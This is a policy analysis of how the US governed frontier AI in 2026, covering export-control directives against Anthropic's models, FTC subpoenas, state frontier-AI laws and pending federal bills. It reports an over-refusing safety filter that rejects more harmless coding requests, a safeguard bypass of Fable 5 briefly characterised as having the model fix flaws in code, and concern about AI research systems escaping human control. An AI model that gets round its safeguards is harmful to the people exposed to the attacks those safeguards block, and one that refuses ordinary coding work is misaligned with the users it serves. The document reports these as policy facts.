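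The panel's date of 2050 gives an *H* of about 24 years. Existing institutions alone would leave 19.2*h*, waiting 11.4*h* and the combination 10.8*h*. Over that period, relying on existing institutions alone is a bad choice. Using them while waiting still leaves 0.6*h* less than waiting alone, the same difference as over six years, so the case for a stopgap does not depend on AGI being close.

The advantage of using existing institutions depends on *e* being positive. A misdirected institution may add to the risk. If *e* is −0.1, using the old institutions until the new ones arrive leaves 4.5*h*, which is worse than the 4.2*h* from waiting. To do no worse than waiting, the misdirected institution would have to bring its replacement forward by about five months, perhaps by causing a scandal that moved Congress to act.

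Risk may also change over time. In the table below, the yearly rate either rises steadily from zero to 2*h* or falls steadily from 2*h* to zero, while the six-year total stays at 6*h*.

| | Steady risk | Rising risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions alone | 4.8*h* | 4.8*h* | 4.8*h* |
| Waiting for better ones | 4.2*h* | 3.3*h* | 5.1*h* |
| Using the old until the new arrive | 3.6*h* | 3.0*h* | 4.2*h* |
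| Delay that cancels the stopgap's gain | 18 months | 8 months | none |

The stopgap gains only half as much when most of the danger lies in the later years, because it works during the safest part of the period. An eight-month delay to the better institution then cancels the gain. If the danger comes early, the stopgap is worth having even if it prevents the better institution from arriving within the six years.

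The risk from AI seems more likely to rise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to AI research probably explained most of the increase.

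In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Shortages of computing power could still slow it. Defences could also improve along with capabilities and keep the risk from rising, though planning on that would be unwise.

Supporters of existing institutions often cite AI's acceleration as a reason to use them. Acceleration does help their case, because it shortens *H* and makes better institutions more likely to come too late. But if better institutions can still arrive in time, acceleration makes each month of delay more harmful. A government that expects the risk to rise should therefore worry more about anything that slows the building of new institutions, including its own stopgap.

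### When waiting for information pays

The model leaves out what people learn while they wait. Hassabis argues against writing rules before people understand the technology better, and says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". That is true of a rule that does net harm or blocks a better one. A rule that is merely useless wastes the time and money spent complying with it.

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a government must choose between two rules, one of which would remove 60% of the risk and the other none. Today it has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, and in a year it will know which rule works. If its choice is permanent, acting now removes an average of 0.6 × 0.6 × 6*h* = 2.16*h* over the six years. Waiting removes nothing in the first year and 0.6 × 5*h* = 3*h* after that. Waiting is better whenever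 the government's chance of choosing correctly today is below five-sixths.

If the government can switch rules after a year without any loss, acting now becomes the better choice. It removes 0.36*h* on average in the first year and 3*h* over the other five, for a total of 3.36*h*. At these odds, waiting would be better only if the wrong rule raised the risk by more than 90% during its one year.

The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard a decision is to undo, as Collingridge's advice implies. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had many faults, but the department was able to lift it after 18 days. The AI Act is much harder to correct. A regulator can update much of its definition of the most powerful models, but the statute's own text attaches the duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock note that this has already caused confusion,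 because it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

Winter and Bullock think that regulation is generally harder to change than people expect, and that governments should make binding decisions under as little uncertainty as possible. But hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Their strategy, radical optionality, is to build this capacity now and hold back heavy rules until they are needed. They would spend almost without limit on this preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted.

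In the model, radical optionality shortens *T*, but it does little to reduce the risk in the meantime, because reporting rules and skilled testers cannot stop a dangerous release by themselves. A government that follows this approach still has to decide whether to use its existing powers if a dangerous model appears next year.

Hassabis wants more than a pause for study. In July he called for an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). His proposal is consistent with his warning about wrong regulation if the body can revise its tests as it learns, which is much easier than amending a statute.

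A government also learns little while it waits if it has no right to demand information from developers. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

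Voluntary access is a poor substitute. Anthropic opened its research to METR for the October assessment but kept the right to redact anything not already public. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but officials who are waiting for such evidence will not find it in the published reports they rely on.

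## Executive powers written for other purposes

The US government can demand information from AI developers, and stop some releases, without an AI statute. Over the past century Congress has given the president and federal agencies wide powers over industry and trade, mostly to deal with wars, foreign threats and dishonest sellers. LawAI doubted that these powers could be enough for full oversight, in which the government would license the hardware behind frontier models, their training and their release. But its 2024 memo identified five powers that could provide part of that oversight.

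### The five main powers

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president decide which contracts a company must fulfil first, and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met safety conditions. LawAI thought this unlikely because no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The president can also approve agreements between companies, which protects them from antitrust suits. Rival developers could use that protection to agree on safety standards, or even a slower pace of training.

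The act also lets the executive demand information. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting by developers relied on this power, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the power goes. LawAI found the public objections to Biden's requirement weak. Ball and Frazier, in *Kicking the Tires* (2026), argue that the power exists to survey industrial capacity, usually through a company's books and records, and that forcing a developer to hand over a model does not fit that purpose. Both may be right, because reporting on a model discloses much less than handing it over.

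Export controls cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 of them. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California may legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular transaction by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. In August 2022, one such letter stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence.

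The export rules are weakest against models that anyone can download, because the rules generally exempt published software. The constitutional protection of free speech also limits them. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that prohibited publishing encryption software. A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may get less protection because nobody can read them as a message.

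Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president could use it to require an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions overseas. But the act does not cover sales between Americans, and it exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights.

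The government can also attach conditions to the money it spends. LawAI suggested contract clauses that would require safe training practices or forbid a contractor from publishing a powerful model before a review. A developer could avoid these clauses by giving up federal business, unless they also barred other contractors from dealing with that developer. In 2026 the government instead proposed contract terms that, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, would give it free rein over the AI tools it buys. Around the same time, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on limits.

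The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can also require companies to hand over confidential information for an industry study, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing.

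### From Mythos to the August framework

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with breakthrough hacking abilities. The company withheld it from the public but gave access to a small group of businesses and, after negotiations with the White House, to the government. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. Ball and Frazier report that a person would need about 20 hours for the same attack.

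By early May the White House was considering a review system for such models. Ball and Frazier thought it had no authority to impose one, and proposed a voluntary testing period instead. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June took a similar form. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with officials. It disclaims any intention to authorise mandatory licensing. The White House science office posted the same day that it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*

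A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

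Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive to Anthropic the next day. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from the letter, in which he required a licence for any foreign national's access and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that its chief executive had refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which largely involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

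Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining it. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls.

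Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the settlement from the company's side. The company had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but rejects more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, computing power for government research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard.

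Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI agreed but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", DW reported.

A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the model's wide launch in July, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described weeks of "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent before the wide release, according to Fortune (2026).

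After the administration finished its unpublished voluntary framework in early August, several senators wrote to ask what it contained, according to the Center for American Progress.

### The legal basis of the directive

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for it. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

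Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, Canadians as well as Russians. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The statute sets out a process of public notice and consultation between agencies. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

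It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Toronto gets an answer from a model, the weights stay on servers in the United States. The department itself treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power.

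The department could reply that access to a model gives away the technology, because a rival can copy much of what the model can do by questioning it repeatedly, a practice known as distillation. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on showing technology to foreigners still exempt that version. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A ban on all foreign access, though, would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters were actually inadequate.

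Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later. If officials can use a doubtful power for 18 days and then withdraw the order, courts may rarely get to decide whether officials had that power.

The directive was legally compatible with the executive order signed ten days earlier, although it went against the policy the White House had announced and many critics saw it as a breach of the order. The order's disclaimer says only that nothing in "this section" authorises mandatory licensing, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies have by law. Developers who took the disclaimer as a promise that no licence would ever be required had misread it.

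### Licensing without a licensing law

The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the directive and the handling of GPT-5.6 together amount to de facto licensing, although no single step does. This description clearly fits Anthropic, which had to get a licence or face prosecution. It fits OpenAI only if the request carried a threat. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later gave some support to the claim that it did. In July he told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if they did not follow the route in the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026).

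The think tank would keep the power to stop a model, but it wants Congress to write a temporary version into law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto.

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman had already described this style of government in *Presidential Regulation*. A president who regulates the economy directly, using powers over emergencies, security and foreign affairs, can skip most of the procedures agencies must follow and faces less strict review in court. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to grow because Congress is deadlocked, theories of strong presidential power have gained support on both the right and the left, and courts defer to presidents on foreign affairs even when the effects are domestic. Judges have also become stricter with ordinary agency rules, which makes direct presidential action more attractive.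 They consider the results less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or normal regulation.

The June directive was formally an agency's action under its own statute, but in practice it had much the same advantages. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Kessler confirmed that no such review took place before the letter to Anthropic and said that none was required.

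Courts may do less to discipline flawed institutions than some people expect. Closer judicial scrutiny after *Loper Bright* may make an agency more careful when it writes a rule, but it may also lead the White House to avoid rules altogether and send private letters instead.

### Was the directive worth its cost?

The best defence of the directive is that officials faced a serious risk and had no better tool. Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, and a company with every reason to protect its investment in Anthropic had reported a hole in the safeguards of a related model available to the public. Sacks says the government tried persuasion first and acted reluctantly. Explaining the order in public could have shown attackers where to look. The department lifted the controls once it was satisfied, and Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry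 standards* that Kessler presented them as a step towards objective standards for the whole government.

The episode does support the premise that some decisions cannot wait. Only three days passed between Fable's release and the directive, and even the best-drafted bill now before Congress would not have helped in June. It also shows that an old law can be applied to a new product, though partly by luck, since Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. If it can soon identify which users are American, an identical directive would leave the model available to them, including any who are criminals.

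The directive looks weakest when judged by whether it did more good than harm. Stopping a model prevents attacks only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no American export order can recall. It also says that government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in making these claims, but the free-market R Street Institute also says that the technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he did not say what the evaluation had found.

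However, Anthropic's customers lost access to both models, including customers that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. The main safety gain was a filter against a technique that seems to have given attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic's promises about future models may prove more valuable, but they are voluntary and the government obtained them in private. A company on better terms with the White House might have received a phone call instead of a letter, and outsiders could not have known whether its model was any safer.

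The directive also made little use of the Commerce Department's long experience. Commerce skipped the procedures it has developed over decades, in which several departments check each application, and used its fastest channel on a kind of product it had never controlled before. The June events are therefore weak evidence that tested institutions hold up under strain.

It is still unclear whether the directive will help or hinder better rules. It led members of both parties to ask for published criteria, and OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. But Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security, while his bureau asked for a 147% increase in its enforcement budget, to $301 million.

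### Training and internal use

In 2026, the government used its powers only when a developer was about to release a model or had just released one. Some of the gravest risks could come earlier. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sent the administration a letter in June warning about AI systems that can automate much of AI research and about the difficulty of keeping them under human control. A developer could use such a system for months without selling access to anyone.

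The executive order barely covers this case. Developers may ask the government to assess a model that is still in development, but the 30-day window counts back from the date they plan to give the model to outside partners, so it never opens if they don't plan to do so. The tests also measure only a model's cyberattack and defence abilities. The Congressional Research Service adds that a short review may miss the risks.

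Within a company, export controls restrict only foreign employees. Mayer Brown explains that under a broad reading of Lutnick's letter, a foreign engineer who maintains a model would need a licence. An American colleague could continue training the same model without one. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The table shows which power comes closest to covering each activity.

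| Activity | Closest existing power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Allocation of chips under the Defense Production Act | Nobody has used it to impose safety conditions |
| Using a model inside the company | Export controls on foreign staff | American staff can carry on |
| Offering access to foreigners | Export controls | Remote use may not be an export |
| Offering access to Americans | FTC action against unfair practices | Slow, and limited to harm to consumers |
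| Publishing a model's weights | Conditions in federal contracts | A developer can refuse the contract |

The Communications Act of 1934 might let a president halt a training run directly. During a war or national emergency, the president can close or seize certain devices that emit radio waves, and a generous reading of the act would include the computers in a data centre. No president has used this power. LawAI doubted that courts would accept such a reading, and Ball and Frazier dismissed the act as a basis for reviewing models.

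The lack of information about training is easier to fix. The power Biden used to require reports is a much less daring basis for action than the theory behind the June directive. The government could ask the few leading developers what they are training and how they use it internally, and would learn things that no export licence would reveal. These reports would also help it decide when a more drastic power was justified.

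### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC has used its old powers in a slower and more ordinary way. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The investigation began in the summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

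Two years earlier LawAI had seen little sign that the FTC wanted a larger role in AI safety. But the memo had described what such a role might look like, based on the agency's cases against companies that failed to protect their customers' data. Most of those companies settled, agreeing to adopt specific security practices and submit to outside audits. In several cases the FTC made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. A similar settlement with a frontier developer could turn voluntary audits into a legal obligation. The ban on deception might also give some force to developers' public promises, since a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be misleading its customers.

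An investigation of this kind could not have stopped Fable 5 in an evening. Its advantage is that the agency must gather evidence and apply a published legal test before it can impose anything, and the company can contest the case. A slow investigation can still do harm, and Anthropic has said that this one could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Consumer protection is nevertheless an awkward tool for dangers such as weapons development, as commentators cited by LawAI observed. A model that a developer uses only internally also has no consumers to protect. The FTC is exposed to political pressure too. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, bears directly on whether the agency could pursue a company that the White House favours.

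## Legislatures that are slow and divided

The White House has had to govern AI with powers written for other purposes because Congress has given it few new ones. None of the more than 150 AI bills that members introduced in 2023 and 2024 became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. By December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, and does not address frontier models.

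Congress is slow on most subjects. To measure deadlock, the political scientist Sarah Binder used newspaper editorials to list the issues facing each two-year Congress since 1947, then counted how many each Congress left unresolved. In "Polarized We Govern?" (2014), she found that deadlock had at times reached about three-quarters of the most prominent issues.

### Where bills die

A bill must pass a House committee, be chosen for a vote by House leaders, and win that vote in the full chamber. It faces similar steps in the Senate. Both chambers must agree on identical wording before the bill goes to the president, and a refusal at any stage can stop it. In September 2026, three senators had bills on an AI kill switch, AI safety and a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable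 for a vote on any of them.

Two of the hurdles require more than a simple majority. Senators can filibuster most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Congress has overridden fewer than one veto in twenty. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so a sponsor will have to reintroduce any AI bill still pending in early January 2027.

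Members also have little technical help. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for two decades, and the House cut its committee staff by about a third. Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, and that he doubted all his colleagues had done the same.

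Because separate bills rarely pass, members attach their proposals to bills that Congress feels it has to pass, above all the annual defence authorisation act. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over President Trump's veto. The defence act of December 2025 included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Rules about the government's own AI fit naturally in a defence bill, but rules for private developers are harder to include because other committees are responsible for them and can object.

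### What the states have passed

State legislatures have moved faster. In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, and no minority can hold up a bill the way 41 US senators can.

California enacted SB 53 in less than nine months. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, after the governor had vetoed his tougher SB 1047, and the governor signed it that September. It has applied since January 2026. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office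 of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act also took about nine months, from March to December 2025, but its text changed a great deal. The version legislators passed in June banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text close to California's. Her amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee large developers, which will have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general will enforce the act, which takes effect in January 2027.

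Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which Representative Lori Trahan calls the nation's first law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026).

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also writes that California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier developers. This appears to be the scheme in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. In its first draft, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, describes such state schemes as voluntary markets for everyday risks, such as a chatbot that steers a teenager towards self-harm, and argues that catastrophic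 risks are too serious for a scheme companies can decline to join.

The state laws do some of the five jobs of AI governance much better than others.

| Job | What the state laws provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Access to the evidence behind them |
| Testing models | Audits in Illinois, certified evaluators in California | A state body that tests models itself |
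| Stopping a release or training run | Nothing | The power to do so |
| Compensating victims | Nothing new, since fines go to the state | A right to damages |
| Steering companies | A duty to follow their own published framework | Limits that the company did not choose |

The summaries of internal risks give California some of what the abandoned Biden reporting rule would have given the federal government.

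An encouraging reading of this record is that the federal system still produced law while Congress was stuck, because the states could act separately. Another reading is that states get only the disclosure duties that industry will accept. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and the leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a consensus is emerging at home and abroad on implementing and publishing such frameworks. Governments would be likely to converge on these rules if they worked well, but also if they placed little burden on developers.

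The fate of the tougher provisions supports the second reading. One governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and another signed the RAISE Act only after its ban was removed. But the duties have grown stricter each year, from disclosure in 2025 to outside audits in 2026, contrary to the second reading's prediction that they would stop at disclosure. The states have shown that legislatures can write useful law quickly, but not that they can give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

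### The fight over preemption

Congress could still preempt the state laws, meaning override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The ban needed only a simple majority in the Senate, because budget bills of this kind cannot be filibustered, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trahan recounts that the White House then tried to put a ban into a defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

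Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, made the cost argument for preemption in testimony to a House committee. He warned that small companies would face a mass of contradictory definitions, paperwork and liability threats, and proposed a "learning period" in which states could not add such burdens. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues), legislators from seven states objected to limits on their powers, citing harms such as deepfakes, lost jobs and the exploitation of vulnerable consumers.

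Thierer's argument is stronger for the hundreds of state bills on hiring, chatbots and insurance than for the frontier laws. The heaviest duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, and New York rewrote its act to match California's. Trahan's reply to the wider economic worry is that many of the world's top AI companies are still in California. That proves little after less than a year, but it counts against predictions that companies would leave quickly.

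In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte offered a compromise, the Great American AI Act. Their draft combined federal rules with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that this could displace all three state frontier laws. The draft also wrote the Commerce Department's testing unit into law, with $100 million a year for three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. But the Cato Institute noted that the unit's provisions would expire after those three years.

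The draft satisfied hardly anyone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

By early December, none of the three main federal bills preempted stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The state laws therefore stand, although the Justice Department can still challenge them in court.

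### The federal bills

Trahan and Obernolte turned the core of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress (*Congress moves at tech pace*, blog post). The House sent the bill to committee, where it was still pending in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan pressed the committee to take it up, calling current federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, 2026).

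The July version borrowed heavily from state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it used California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required large developers to publish frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their risks continuously. The bill would also have overridden the state laws it borrowed from in those areas.

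Its most interesting section let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could take effect without notice if the danger was urgent enough, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

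No other federal official could use another route to restrict a model on these grounds. If the section had been law in June, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 in one evening, provided it could identify a danger on that scale. It would have had to state its reasons, and Anthropic would have had a clear way to contest them. The bill would also have covered training and internal use, which export controls barely cover.

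Trahan has since announced a revised version. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest power | Order fixes, or pause a model if its developer fails to control catastrophic risk | Refuse a licence, without which a developer cannot release an advanced model | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
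| Who tests models | Independent evaluators with access inside the largest companies | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Republican sponsor | None so far | None | One |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with AI systems that speed up AI research. It would let the regulator require a minimum of human oversight, and so in effect forbid fully automated research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The Act covers more of the five jobs than either of the other bills.

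The bills also have different timetables. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write three main sets of rules. If Congress passed a bill with that deadline in March 2027, the rules would be due by September. If the SAFE AI Act passed the same month, its 18-month delay would mean most of its measures started in September 2028.

All three bills would create a new regulator inside an existing department and give it legal powers that the department's testing unit lacks today, but those powers alone would not make it competent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan, warns that mandatory testing has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent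 than a private testing industry that does not yet exist. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, if Congress funds it. The July FRONTIER Act acknowledged the risk that private evaluators would become too close to the companies paying them, and included a requirement that Congress's auditors report on the evaluators' independence every year.

A regulator inside the Commerce Department would also be subject to the department's politics. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules and license the evaluators. That arrangement would not prevent another dismissal like Collin Burns's in April. The bill's procedure for emergency orders offers better protection because it would make a biased decision easier to see and challenge.

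### The midterm elections and the veto

In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. At least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands, according to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Trahan takes the result as a mandate for AI rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centres, and the clearest votes on AI were local ones on data centres, where residents worry about electricity bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few people's votes outside such contests.

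Hashim still expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might finish with 56 senators and up to 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to defeat a filibuster, which looks achievable. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans, which is much harder.

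Divided governments can still pass major legislation. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew counted important laws passed between 1947 and 1990 and found almost as many when the president's opponents controlled Congress as when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. But the parties have moved much further apart since then.

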